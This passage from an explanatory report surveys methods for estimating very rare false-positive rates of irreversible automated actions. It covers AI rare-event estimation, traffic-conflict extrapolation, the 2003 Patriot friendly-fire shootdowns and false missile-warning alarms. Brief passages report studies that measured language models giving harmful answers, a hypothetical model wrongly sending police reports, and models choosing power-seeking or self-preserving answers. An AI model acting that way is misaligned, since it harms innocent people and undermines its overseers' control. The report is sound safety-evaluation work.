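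Another method applies splitting to activations. Splitting needs small random changes, which are hard to make in text because replacing one word can have a large effect. Activations are lists of numbers, so a program can shift them slightly. The score is the target's logit minus the highest other logit, so the target has the highest logit when the score is above zero. The method starts with 2,000 activations from real inputs. At each level, it keeps roughly the top 40% by score, copies them until there are 2,000 again, and moves the copies in 900 small steps. Estimating a probability of 1 in a billion takes about 23 levels.

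To keep the moves realistic, the method requires an estimate of how likely each activation is, including activations far outside the recorded sample. Parulekar and Liu assume a Student-t distribution, which resembles a normal distribution but gives extreme values more probability. They tested this choice on 12 targets with hexadecimal inputs and the two-layer model. One of the 12 estimates was at least a thousand times too low with their standard setting, compared with 11 with a normal distribution. It is hard to tell from the recorded activations which distribution is right about extreme values, since the sample contains few if any of them. The method may also count activations that no actual text would produce.

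To compare methods that sometimes return zero, Parulekar and Liu define a loss that stays finite. For a true probability p and an estimate p̂, it is proportional to

∫ (from p to p̂) (t − p) × (t + ε)^(−α) dt,

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The exponent α sets the relative cost of the two kinds of error. At α = 1.5, estimates ten times too low and ten times too high cost almost the same. At α = 2, the loss is almost the same as the main one that Wu and Hilton used, and the low estimate costs nearly five times as much as the high one. The table gives average losses, with lower numbers better.

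| Method | Equal costs: 1 / 2 / 4 layers | Underestimates cost more: 1 / 2 / 4 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting on activations | 17 / 51 / 28 | 670 / 20,500 / 4,500 |
| QLD, corrected | 67 / 54 / 47 | 8 / 2,000 / 860 |
| Importance sampling, separate positions | 225 / 443 / 707 | 84,000 / 338,000 / 538,000 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 456 / 453 / 380 | 312,000 / 285,000 / 279,000 |

Splitting performs best when overestimates and underestimates are penalized equally, although its lead on the two-layer model is small. When underestimates are penalized more, QLD performs best because it tends to overestimate. That bias suits an irreversible trigger, since underestimating the false-positive rate may release a system that reports innocent people, while overestimating it may delay one that was good enough.

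QLD tends to overestimate, but its estimates are not upper bounds. At α = 2, overestimating a probability in this range produces a loss of at most about 20, even if the estimate is 100%. QLD's average loss on hexadecimal inputs with the two-layer model was 14,600, so some of its estimates must have been far too low. Parulekar and Liu say that their own method's estimates are not certified bounds either, and that developers should combine them with other evidence.

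The reference values are uncertain too. A target with a probability of 1 in a billion is hit only about four times in 4.3 billion runs, so its measured probability has a relative standard error of 48%. When Parulekar and Liu dropped targets with fewer than 20 hits, splitting no longer consistently beat QLD at equal compute, though it kept its advantage on the rarer of the remaining targets. Splitting also takes 300 to 400 times as long as QLD for each target.

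### Rare outputs for a fixed input

When the model's whole answer is a single token, the developers can read π(x) directly, because the model computes a probability for "report" before it picks a token. They need to sample only when the decision depends on a longer text, such as written reasoning or a series of commands.

*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* uses the same fact to obtain reference values for its tests. Suppose the event is that a certain token appears somewhere in the next 50. One can generate ordinary outputs and, for each one, add up the probability that the model gives the token at each step, as long as the token has not already appeared. On average, this sum equals the probability of the event. Every output contributes to the estimate, even if the token never appears in it. For the rarest events in the study, with probabilities of around 1 in a billion, this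 gave reference values with standard errors of about 1%.

Most events have no such shortcut, so the study's estimation method does not use it. The method trains a modified version of the model to produce the event more often, and uses that version as the proposal distribution. An output y of L tokens then gets the weight

w(y) = Π (from i = 1 to L) p(y_i | earlier tokens) / q(y_i | earlier tokens),

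where p is the original model's probability and q is the modified model's. Small differences accumulate over a long output. If the modified model makes each of 50 tokens 10% more likely, the output's weight is 1/1.1^50, or about 1 in 117. If it amplifies some routes to the event much more than others, the weights become very uneven and the estimate unreliable.

Training therefore has to make the event common while keeping the modified model close to the original. At each of 300 steps, the method generates 128 outputs and adjusts the weights to increase

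S − λ × R.

S is a *surrogate*, a score that rises as the event becomes more likely. The method uses a surrogate because the event is too rare at first to guide training. For a single-token event, S is the average logarithm of the token's probability at each step. R measures how far the modified model's probabilities have moved from the original's. The method raises λ when the importance weights become too uneven and lowers it when they are more even than necessary.

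For a model that can send police reports by itself, S could be the probability of starting the command that sends one. If the model could also contact the police by email, this surrogate would not make such emails more common and might make them rarer, so the estimate could miss most of the risk from emails. *Iterative Unalignment* therefore treats a surrogate that misses part of the event as worse than one that covers too much, since an overly broad surrogate mainly wastes samples on outputs that don't count.

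### How much the modified model saves

The tests covered 319 events on two models, GPT-2 Small with about 120 million parameters and Gemma-2 with about 2.6 billion. In most events, a particular token had to appear within 10, 30 or 50 tokens. In others, several tokens had to appear, or a simple classifier had to rate the output as profane. For four examples on GPT-2 Small, the table shows how many outputs each method needed for 95% of its estimates to fall within a factor of ten of the true probability. The last column includes training, and its first entry is an average over ten events.

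| Event | Probability | Plain samples | Weighted samples | Reduction in total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One rare token within 50 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | 92 million | 1,100 | 949 times |
| "the", "was", "connect" in that order within 10 | 1 in 800,000 | 2.4 million | 1,152 | 35 times |
| "the", "was", "connect" in any order within 10 | 1 in 270,000 | 805,000 | 4,096 | 11 times |
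| "the", "was", "and" in that order within 10 | 1 in 390 | 1,156 | 96 | none, 59 times dearer |

For single-token events on GPT-2 Small with probabilities between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million, the average saving was more than 800 times at every level of accuracy shown. The saving grows as events become rarer, because plain sampling takes more compute while training takes the same amount. It shrinks when an event requires several tokens, especially if they can come in any order, because the modified model then has to cover more ways of producing the event. For comparable events within ten tokens, estimation took about 1,400 samples on Gemma-2, compared with 350 on GPT-2 Small.

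The estimates are still rough. With 128 samples after training, the 95th-percentile error for GPT-2 Small events rarer than 1 in 10 million averaged 1.17 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 15. If an event's true probability were 1 in 100 million, the estimate could fall between 1 in 1.5 billion and 1 in 7 million. The estimates are accurate enough to distinguish a rate of 1 in a million from 1 in a billion, but not to show that a system narrowly meets its target.

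*Iterative Unalignment* also explains why squared relative error, a common measure, can hide underestimation. An estimate ten times the true value scores 81, while an estimate of zero scores only 1, so a method that nearly always returns zero can look better than one that is sometimes ten times too high. In a preliminary test, the event with the worst and most consistently low estimates showed the largest improvement by this measure.

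### Steering, copying and random walks

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, build a proposal without training. They average a model's activations over safe examples and over unsafe ones, then add the difference to the activations while the model writes, which makes unsafe answers more common. To keep the weights even, they can mix in the original model's probabilities or switch back to the original model after the first few tokens. They choose among these settings with the cross-entropy method.

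They tested five models of about 1 to 14 billion parameters on 313 harmful requests and used another model to judge the answers. One model, Llama-3.1-8B, gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it always chose its most likely token. When it sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. Estimates using the steered model required 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling, and about 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. They could not check much smaller estimates, because their reference values came from only 10,000 samples per request.

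Angell and colleagues also had a model rephrase each request in 25 ways that were not meant to trick the target model. The probability of a harmful answer often changed by several orders of magnitude. In one example, it rose from an estimated 5 in a trillion for the original wording to 1.5 in a thousand for another. If a reporting model is equally sensitive to how people phrase benign messages, testing it many times on one typical thriller chapter would reveal little about how it would respond to the next one.

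*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that leaves the model unchanged and redistributes computing effort instead. The method generates many answers in parallel, pausing at intervals to group the partial answers by how close they seem to the rare event, based on the model's activations. It then continues about the same number from each group.

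Suppose that 10 of 1,000 half-written answers look dangerous. The method might draw 500 copies from those 10 and 500 from the other 990. The dangerous group keeps 1% of the total weight, so each of its copies carries 1/50,000 of the total. The model then continues each copy by sampling, so copies of the same answer can develop differently. The estimate is unbiased however the method groups the answers. If the definition of the event changes, the same samples can still be used, whereas a proposal built for the old definition may not cover the new one. As with splitting, grouping saves no samples if dangerous answers can't be distinguished from the others until the last word.

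Also in 2026, Dorman and colleagues sampled whole outputs with a random walk that repeatedly changes a text and favours versions with a higher score. Their experiments mainly measured the readability of children's stories. *Iterative Unalignment* tested the random walk on its own single-token events, with 38% more computing power than its own method. The random walk estimated moderately rare events accurately but recorded no hits for events rarer than about 1 in 100,000. The test comes from a paper that proposes a competing method, although it used the same events and reference values for both methods.

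### Benign traffic

None of these studies measured how often a model wrongly takes an irreversible action on natural benign traffic. The work on inputs used random strings of tokens, and the work on outputs held the prompt fixed.

| Study | Source of chance | Models | Event | Rarest probability checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and Hilton | Input | 1 to 4 layers | One token ranks highest | 1 in a billion |
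| Parulekar and Liu | Input | 1 to 4 layers | One token ranks highest | 1 in a billion |
| *Iterative Unalignment* | Output | 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters | Tokens appear, or text is profane | about 1 in a billion |
| Angell and colleagues | Output | about 1 to 14 billion parameters | Harmful or misleading answer | about 1 in 10,000 |

Angell and colleagues came closest to testing benign inputs with 40 harmless but leading questions, 20 that might draw flattery from the model and 20 that might make it invent facts. They chose leading questions because a typical safe prompt has a negligible probability of producing either. They suggest modeling ordinary users' prompts and estimating how often failures occur across them, but leave this to future work.

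In the work on inputs, the events studied suit a trigger better than the inputs do. Wu and Hilton consider single-token outputs at temperature zero unrealistic, because a company worried about one word could filter it out. But when a model answers "report" or "ignore", that word is the decision. The greater difficulty is that g(x) is unknown for real messages, though it is easy to calculate for independent tokens. Wu and Hilton suggest generating the inputs with a separate language model, but the estimate would then be only as accurate as that model's imitation of real traffic.

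Estimating π(x) precisely for each sampled input does not solve the problem of missing rare inputs either. Suppose the company draws 100,000 benign messages at random and learns π(x) exactly for each. One benign message in 10 million is of a kind that the model always reports, and every other has a 1 in a trillion chance of being reported. The true false-positive rate is about 1 in 10 million. But 99% of such samples contain no messages of the kind that is always reported, and from those samples the company would estimate a rate of 1 in a trillion, which is 100,000 times too low.

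If none of 100,000 random messages has a substantial chance of causing a report, then by the rule of three, as many as 3 in 100,000 messages could still be ones that the model always reports. Estimating π(x) more precisely for the tested messages can't reduce this upper bound without assumptions about the untested ones. To justify a smaller bound, the company would need evidence about how π(x) varies between messages, which it could get, for example, by extrapolating from the highest values in the sample.

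The output methods are more useful for messages that the company already suspects of causing false reports. If a thriller chapter has caused one, the company can use these methods to estimate whether the model would report it once in a thousand readings or once in a billion, and whether a change to the model has helped. The tests should include many rewordings of the chapter, since the probability for a single version may be unrepresentative.

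## Extrapolating from the highest scores of harmless inputs

By the rule of three, 100,000 benign messages without a false positive give an upper bound of 3 in 100,000 on the false-positive rate, however close the highest score came to the trigger. When a trigger fires at a threshold score, a developer can also fit a curve to the highest benign scores and extend it to the threshold. This estimate can be far below 3 in 100,000, but it depends on how the curve behaves where there are no data.

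### The generalized Pareto distribution

The curve comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. The developer picks a high level u that only a small share of benign scores exceed, and keeps the amounts y by which those scores exceed it. By the Pickands–Balkema–de Haan theorem, as u rises, the distribution of these excesses approaches a *generalized Pareto distribution*, for which

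P(excess > y) = (1 + ξ × y/σ)^(−1/ξ).

The *scale* σ, in the same units as the score, sets how quickly the tail falls off just above u. The *shape* ξ sets how the tail behaves at higher scores. At ξ = 0 the formula becomes e^(−y/σ), so each increase of σ in the score divides the remaining share by about 2.7. If ξ is positive, the tail falls more slowly and never ends. No input can score more than σ/|ξ| above u when ξ is negative.

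The theorem requires the scores to be independent draws from one distribution, with a tail regular enough that the sample maximum, suitably rescaled, converges to a limiting distribution as the sample grows. Most continuous textbook distributions qualify. The level u must also be high enough, but the theorem doesn't give a minimum. Analysts therefore raise u step by step and look for a range in which the fitted shape stays constant and the average excess over u changes linearly with u.

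### A trigger ten scale units away

Suppose one benign input in 1,000 scores above u and the trigger lies 10 scale units above u. The false-positive rate is then 0.001 × (1 + 10ξ)^(−1/ξ), where ξ is the shape. At shape 0, this is 0.001 × e^(−10), or about 4.5 in 100 million. At shape 0.2, it is 0.001 × 3^(−5), or about 4 in a million. At shape −0.1, the rate is zero because the tail ends at the trigger.

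A test on 100,000 benign inputs would produce about 100 scores above u. The table shows how many of those 100 would fall beyond various distances under each curve. The last row keeps shape 0 and the same trigger but makes the scale 25% larger.

| Shape | Beyond 1 unit | Beyond 2 | Beyond 3 | Beyond 5 | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 35 | 11 | 2.8 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 0 | 37 | 14 | 5.0 | 0.7 | 4.5 in 100 million |
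| 0.2 | 40 | 19 | 9.5 | 3.1 | 4 in a million |
| 0, larger scale | 45 | 20 | 9.1 | 1.8 | 3.4 in 10 million |

The counts beyond 3 units vary by two or three between samples by chance. The last two rows are almost impossible to tell apart, even though their false-positive rates differ by a factor of 12. When the developer fits both parameters by maximum likelihood, the standard error of the shape is about (1 + ξ)/√n for n exceedances. With 100 exceedances and an estimate of 0, the 95% interval runs from about −0.2 to 0.2, which includes every shape in the table.

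More data narrow the range of estimates slowly. With 10,000 exceedances, the standard error of the shape parameter falls to 0.01, and values within two standard errors of 0 give rates between 1.4 in 100 million and 1.1 in 10 million. But collecting 10,000 exceedances takes 10 million benign inputs, and if none of them meets the trigger, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3 in 10 million without extrapolation. Extrapolating lowers that bound by a factor of about three but requires an assumption about the tail.

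That assumption can also fail for well-behaved scores, because the theorem describes a limit. Normal and lognormal distributions both have a limiting shape of 0. If the developer assumes shape 0 and matches the scale to the tail just above u, the predicted rate in the example is 4.5 in 100 million for both. The true rate is 67 times lower for normal scores and 87 times higher for lognormal ones. A lognormal score is the exponential of a normal one, so reporting the exponential of a score instead of the score itself can turn an overestimate into an underestimate.

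### Forecasting rare behaviour of language models

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) applied this kind of extrapolation to language models in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. Each query has an *elicitation probability* p, the chance that the model's answer shows a given behaviour. If the behaviour is sending a police report, p is the probability π(x) for one message. They aim to estimate how large p becomes for the riskiest queries in a deployment much larger than the test.

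They convert p to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which spreads out the tiny probabilities. Let S(ψ) be the share of queries that score above ψ. They take the ten highest scores in the test and fit a straight line,

log S(ψ) = a × ψ + b.

This is a generalized Pareto tail with its shape fixed at 0 and its scale at −1/a. Setting S to 1/n gives −(log n + b)/a as the score that one query in n exceeds. They call this the Gumbel-tail method, because the maximum has a Gumbel limiting distribution when the shape is 0. They expect a shape of 0 by analogy with the way a model's error falls during training, but do not derive it.

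For the invented chat service, suppose that one benign message in 100 has a reporting probability above 10^−8, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 10^−6. The exponent shrinks by a quarter, from 8 to 6. If the extrapolation follows a straight line, it shrinks by another quarter for each further factor of ten, to 4.5 for one message in 10,000 and about 1.1 for one in a billion. The riskiest message in a day's traffic would then have roughly a 9% chance of causing a report. Adding up the probabilities for all billion messages gives about 30 wrongful reports a day, a false-positive rate of 3 in 100 million. Most of those reports would come from messages that each have less than a 1% chance of causing one.

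Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on requests for dangerous information about 10 chemical and 9 biological subjects, with up to 100,000 machine-written queries for each. They used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base versions. In another experiment, they wrote 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions a company gives a model, and measured how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose a power-seeking or self-preserving answer to multiple-choice questions. They compared their line with a log-normal model fitted to all the scores in the test. The table gives the average logarithmic errors as factors.

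| Quantity forecast | Gumbel-tail method | Log-normal model |
|---|---|---|
| Highest p among 10,000 to 90,000 misuse queries | 47 | 235 |
| Share of misuse queries with p above a threshold, from 1,000 queries | 6 | 11,000 |
| Chance of at least one harmful output, from 1,000 queries | 19 | 330 |
| Share of system prompts that lead to a misaligned choice | 11 | 13,000 |

The shares in the second and fourth rows are the nearest equivalents of a false-positive rate. The log-normal model does badly on them because ordinary queries determine its tail. The Gumbel-tail method underestimated the highest p in 34% of forecasts, compared with 72% for the log-normal model. For an irreversible action, a method whose forecasts are too low a third of the time still needs a safety margin. Jones and colleagues list uncertainty estimates among the improvements still needed.

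They assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution. They warn that relying on ten scores makes the forecast sensitive to the particular test set, which may also be too small to show the extreme tail. Their simulated deployments were at most a thousand times larger than the tests, and they expect that forecasting for billions of queries would take only slightly more extrapolation. But going from 1,000 messages to a billion is a factor of a million, and the effect of a small error in the line's slope grows with every factor of ten.

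### Later tests on language models

The most thorough later test, in Schwarzer and Niekum's *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026), used real prompts from WildChat that its metadata marks as toxic, and scored each by the probability that the model's reply would begin with an offensive word. For all eleven models tested, from 270 million to 32 billion parameters, the forecast was too low, which is the dangerous direction. In one case, chosen to illustrate a large error, a line fitted to 250 prompts underestimated the highest probability among another 2,050 by a factor of about 60, even though the second set was only about eight times as large.

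Schwarzer and Niekum trace the error to three sources:

- **Chance in the highest scores.** Even if the tail is exactly exponential, the few scores behind the line vary from sample to sample. With ten scores, the usual fitting procedure tends to make the forecast too high.
- **Curvature.** A tail that falls more slowly than an exponential makes the forecast too low, and one that falls faster makes it too high. Using more than ten scores reduces the chance error but can increase this one, because the line has to fit a wider stretch of the tail.
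- **A kind of input missing from the test.** If the highest scores in deployment come from a rare kind of prompt that the test set lacks, the line describes only the other prompts, and the forecast is too low.

A generalized Pareto fit with a free shape parameter can reduce the second error but not the third. The opposite problem, overestimation, can arise when a score has a ceiling, because deployment scores level off near the maximum while the line keeps rising. Schwarzer and Niekum suggest that this explains the overestimates they found with message length and an automatic toxicity rating.

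One proposal is to train the model until its tail is easier to extrapolate. In an artificial task, in which prompts tried to extract a secret password, this cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. A first attempt on the toxic prompts also improved the forecasts, but the models then answered ordinary prompts mostly with asterisks. A gentler version preserved normal answers to 79 of 80 ordinary prompts and cut the squared error by a factor of 3.2. A company could train a reporting model in the same way, but it would have to repeat its other tests afterwards because the model would have changed.

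Angell and colleagues also used extreme value theory to forecast the riskiest unseen query, and report that it worked. However, their test was easy. They randomly split 7,725 rewordings of 309 harmful requests, using 30% for fitting and 70% for checking, so they extrapolated by little more than a factor of two, and most requests would have had versions in both parts. Parulekar and Liu suggest using more precise estimates of each p in the forecast by Jones and colleagues, but greater precision would not make up for a kind of query missing from the sample.

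### Near misses and crashes

Road-safety researchers have used the method for longer and can check its results against real accidents. Their score is how close two vehicles came to colliding, and the "trigger" is a gap of zero. Songchitruksa and Tarko (2006), in *The extreme value theory approach to safety estimation*, filmed 12 junctions with traffic lights for eight hours each. They measured the time between one vehicle leaving the point where two paths cross and the next reaching it, then extrapolated to zero. At seven of the 12 junctions, the estimated number of right-angle crashes lay within the 95% interval from historical crash records. Eight hours of filming gave very uncertain estimates, and a simulation suggested that three to six weeks would match the precision of four years of crash counts. The crash records covered 1997 to 2000, according to the project's full report, *Using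 Imaging Technology to Evaluate Highway Safety*, so the study tested agreement with past crashes, not prediction of later ones.

Orsini, in *A Conflict-Based Approach for Road Safety Analysis*, had more success on an Italian highway. At about 90% of the measured sites, the historical crash rate fell within the 95% interval of the prediction. Such agreement means less when the intervals are wide, as in Liu, Prato and Markkula (2026), *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts Using Machine Learning-Based Microsimulation*. They simulated five junctions in Leeds for five separate hours each, with driver behaviour learned from recorded traffic. They then fitted a generalized Pareto distribution to the near misses and compared the predictions with police records for 2021 to 2023. When they fitted each hour separately and averaged the five predictions, all five junctions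 fell within the intervals from the police records. But a junction with three crashes in three years has an interval from 0.21 to 2.92 crashes a year, so a prediction several times too low could still fall within it.

When they pooled the five hours before fitting, only three junctions passed. At one junction, the prediction dropped from 1.79 crashes a year to 0.01. At another, the fitted shape parameter was −0.33, which put the end of the tail about 0.2 seconds short of a collision. The predicted crash rate there was therefore zero, although the police had recorded two crashes. A fitted rate of zero should never reassure the developer of an irreversible trigger, because a small error in estimating a negative shape parameter is enough to produce it.

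Even so, extrapolation was much more accurate than counting the simulated crashes, which implied 47,304 crashes a year at one junction, compared with 2.67 in the police records. The driver model was trained on many near misses but hardly any crashes, so only its near misses were realistic. Simulations of a weapon or a chat service may have the same weakness, since ordinary records contain far more high-scoring harmless inputs than false positives.

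### Where the extrapolation breaks

**Scores with jumps.** Liu and colleagues also ran a standard simulator in which drivers follow fixed rules. Its near misses bunched at certain values instead of thinning out smoothly. At four of the five junctions, the fitted shape was below −1, where the estimates are not valid, and at the fifth the predicted crash rate was zero. A trigger that combines a learned score with fixed rules could behave the same way. If the invented service adds a large bonus whenever a message names a real person, the developer can't use the scores of messages without names to estimate how high messages with names will score, and would have to fit the two groups separately.

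Fitting tails separately also helps when one kind of benign input scores much higher than the rest. In the invented service, crime fiction makes up one message in 1,000, so 100,000 random messages contain only about 100 chapters, and very few of those would be extreme for fiction. The company could collect 100,000 chapters, fit their tail separately, and multiply the resulting rate by fiction's share of the traffic. It can do this only for kinds of message it knows about. Schwarzer and Niekum simulated an unknown kind in their password task, where specially optimized prompts made up 0.32% of the total. A test set of 44 prompts usually contained none of them, and their high scores could not be predicted from those of the other prompts.

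High scores can also come in clusters, for example from one novelist. Keeping only the highest score from each author makes the sample closer to independent.

**Failures without near misses.** Extrapolation assumes that false positives are more extreme versions of inputs that almost met the trigger, but some have a different cause. An airliner whose transponder sends the wrong identity may jump from an ordinary score to a hostile classification, and a missile-warning system that processes training-exercise data as live can show a full attack with no smaller false alarm before it. The choice of score can also hide near misses. Orsini notes that in many crashes nobody tries to avoid the collision, so a score based on sudden braking would miss drivers who never saw the other car.

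The developer has to estimate the rate of such faults separately and add it to the extrapolated one.

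## Incident records of automated air defence and missile warning

Some faults come to light only after a system enters service, as happened with the Patriot, a US air-defence missile system. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot crews shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen. Investigators published enough detail to trace both cases from radar track to launch.

A Patriot battery tracks objects by radar. Its software classifies each track, and a small crew decides whether to fire. Raytheon, the manufacturer, describes this as "automated operations" with human override, according to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*. In Iraq, the batteries were deployed to stop ballistic missiles. They had no assigned role against aircraft, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, but they could defend themselves against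 anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal.

### The Tornado

In the early hours of March 23, 2003, a US Patriot battery shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both airmen. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises a British board of inquiry's findings. The Tornado was the second of a pair, and as it began its descent, its flight path met the Patriot software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile. The battery's display showed a missile heading straight for the battery. The system queried the aircraft's *identification friend or foe* (IFF) transponder, which should have replied automatically, but got no answer. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired, as their rules of engagement allowed. An article on The Cove, an Australian Army website, puts the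 time from classification to destruction at three minutes.

The crew decided to fire with little to go on besides the software's classification of the object. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach headquarters only through a radio relay at a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider airspace. They had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. The board thought that if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed.

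Earlier decisions mattered as much. The software's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and the board thought they should have been much narrower and based on the known threat from Iraq. The battery lacked the codes for a second, unencrypted IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used. The Tornado's transponder had passed a check on the ground, but there is no firm evidence that it answered any query during the mission. The board thought the most likely explanation was a power failure that the cockpit did not display.

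US Central Command, which ran the war, attributed the misidentification to the transponder and found no negligence by the crew, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British board listed the transponder as one of eight contributory factors.

The British list is more useful for estimating a rate because it shows that two conditions had to occur together, a flight path like a missile's and a missing reply. Suppose that one friendly flight in 100 has such a path and one in 100 gives no reply. If the two are independent, one flight in 10,000 meets both conditions, or about four in a war with 41,000 friendly flights. McCarthy (2013), in *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, warns that risk calculations often wrongly assume this kind of independence.

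### The F/A-18 and the F-16

Ten days later, two US Navy F/A-18s were returning to their carrier past Karbala in central Iraq. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) gives the sequence from Central Command's summary. A Patriot battery identified one of the jets as an Iraqi missile and told a command centre, which labelled its track as a missile. Seconds later, another battery closer to the front made the same mistake and concluded that the missile was heading for it. The matching reports made the operators at all three sites more confident. The centre ordered a launch, and two missiles killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. The crews also broke the rules for preparing to launch, according to NBC News Clone's *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, a copy of an NBC News report.

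The agreement between the batteries was weak evidence, since two sets of the same equipment can make the same mistake. Central Command's summary does not explain why a jet looked like a ballistic missile, or how much of the error began in the software. But there are signs that the software contributed. *Patriot = H.A.L.?* (2004), by Robert Riggs, a television reporter embedded with a Patriot battery, describes crews seeing incoming missiles that did not exist and friendly aircraft displayed as missiles.

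The army also had earlier warning of the problem. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a US Army Research Laboratory study, reports that a series of operational tests had shown the software misclassifying tracks. Developers did not fully fix the problem, and crews' training did not cover it. Under the aviation rule that a calculated probability cannot outweigh experience of the failure, those tests should have counted against running the system largely automatically.

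Between the two shootdowns, a US F-16 pilot mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy missile site and fired a missile at it, damaging its radar but injuring nobody. SpaceNews reports that the battery had locked on to the aircraft. This was a false positive if the trigger is defined as a lock-on, but not if it is defined as a decision to launch, which the battery never made. There were other lock-ons too. The National Interest's *Fact* quotes an account by Lambeth in which "more than a few" aircrews had to take evasive action after a Patriot radar locked on to them. An exact count would have been valuable evidence about rare errors such as the shootdowns, because lock-ons are far more common.

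### One numerator, several denominators

Hawley counts 11 engagements by US Patriot units in the war, nine against Iraqi missiles and two against friendly aircraft. The share against friendly aircraft is therefore 18%, with a two-sided 95% interval of about 2% to 52%. *Patriot = H.A.L.?* gives three of 12, or 25%, apparently because it includes the F-16.

Both figures are false shares of triggers (decisions to fire), so they depend on how many missiles Iraq launched. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles instead of nine, and the batteries had engaged them all and made the same two mistakes, the false share would have been 0.2%. The Defense Science Board notes that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks, but that in Iraq friendly flights outnumbered the missiles it engaged by more than 4,000 to one.

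The average also combines two triggers with different false shares. When the software reported a ballistic missile and a US unit fired, the target was real nine times out of ten. When it reported an anti-radiation missile, the only known engagement was the Tornado. Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* gives a Central Command spokesperson's list of the munitions Iraq launched, which includes no anti-radiation missiles. In the published record, the false share for that trigger was therefore 100%, though from a single case.

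Other denominators give very different rates. The Defense Science Board counts about 60 Patriot fire units and 41,000 coalition flights in 30 days. The flight count is consistent with UPI (2003)'s figure of more than 1,000 aircraft over Iraq every day. The total of 22 Patriot missiles fired comes from a White House official quoted by NBC News.

| Denominator | Size | Friendly aircraft hit or fired on |
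|---|---|---|
| US engagements | 11 | 2, or 18% |
| Patriot missiles fired | 22 | 3 missiles, or 14% |
| Days of operation, summed over fire units | 1,800 | 1 in 900 |
| Coalition flights | 41,000 | 1 in 20,500 |
| Pairs of one flight and one fire unit | 2.46 million | 1 in 1.2 million |

The rate per flight comes closest to a false-positive rate. Two events in 41,000 flights give an upper bound of about 1 in 6,500. But many flights probably never came within range of a Patriot, while others passed several. If only a tenth of the flights came within range, the rate among those was about 1 in 2,000.

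The last row assumes the opposite extreme, that every flight passed every fire unit. The board estimates "millions" of possible observations of friendly aircraft, and points out that even very unlikely failures could then cause losses. Nobody appears to have published a count of actual observations, so the rate per friendly track could be anywhere between about 1 in 2,000 and 1 in a million, depending on assumptions about where the aircraft flew.

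A single track can be tested many times, because the software can change its classification as the aircraft turns or descends. A flight that stays in view for ten minutes therefore has more chances to meet the trigger than one that crosses the edge of the radar's range. A false-positive rate per minute of tracking would allow for this, but it would still combine level flight and the descents that resemble an attack into one average.

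With nine real missiles, a reasonable target of keeping the expected false share below 1% would allow about 0.09 mistaken shootdowns in the whole war, or 1 in 450,000 flights. By the rule of three, confirming that rate would take 1.35 million flights without a mistaken shootdown, about 33 times the number flown in the war.

### The records that would give a rate

To calculate a false-positive rate, the army would need a log of every track that each battery followed, including the great majority where nothing went wrong. For each track, the log would have to show its duration, every classification by the software, any IFF reply, whether the crew was free to fire, and what the crew did. Analysts could then identify the friendly tracks by comparing the log with flight records.

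Such a log would also separate the software's mistakes from the crews'. Suppose it contained a million friendly tracks, of which the software classified 40 as missiles and crews shot down two. The software's false-positive rate would be 40 in a million, and the crews would have stopped 38 of the 40 mistakes. A developer who knew only about the shootdowns might put the software's rate at two in a million and expect fully automatic firing to cause two losses in a similar war, when the actual number would be about 40.

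Engagement counts also leave out correct classifications. According to Arms Control Today, Patriot batteries did not fire at six other Iraqi missiles because of where the crews expected them to land. If the trigger is a classification as a missile, and the software identified those six correctly, there were at least 15 correct triggers. If the two shootdowns were the only errors, the false share would be 12%. But the lock-ons and phantom missiles suggest many more errors, so the true share could be well above 18%.

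### False warnings of missile attack

Missile-warning systems come closer to producing such a log. Officers assess each warning before anyone considers a launch, so a false warning leaves a record without causing a catastrophe.

On November 9, 1979, displays at NORAD, the US-Canadian command that watches for missile attacks, showed a large Soviet attack because data from an exercise had entered the live system. On June 3 and June 6, 1980, a faulty chip made displays at other US command posts show incoming missiles, in numbers that kept changing. Each time, officers checked the satellites and radars directly and found no attack. In October 1980, Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater reported that from January 1979 through June 1980, there had been about 150 alarms that needed evaluation as a possible attack and about 3,700 routine alerts.

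This was, in effect, shadow operation. If the displays had triggered launches automatically, these two faults alone would have caused three launches in seven months. The June alarms also show why a developer should count faults separately from alarms. The same chip produced both, so they are two dangerous events but only one observation of how often new faults arise.

Several researchers have tried to convert alarm counts into a probability of mistaken nuclear war. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013) treated false alarms as random arrivals and combined their frequency with the chance that leaders would mistake one for an attack and launch. But no false alarm has led to a launch, so researchers have to assume that chance because they cannot estimate it from the records.

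A longer list of minor alarms does not solve the problem. Suppose a country has N false alarms a year for T years and never launches by mistake. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/(N × T) for the chance of a launch per alarm. Multiplying by N alarms a year gives

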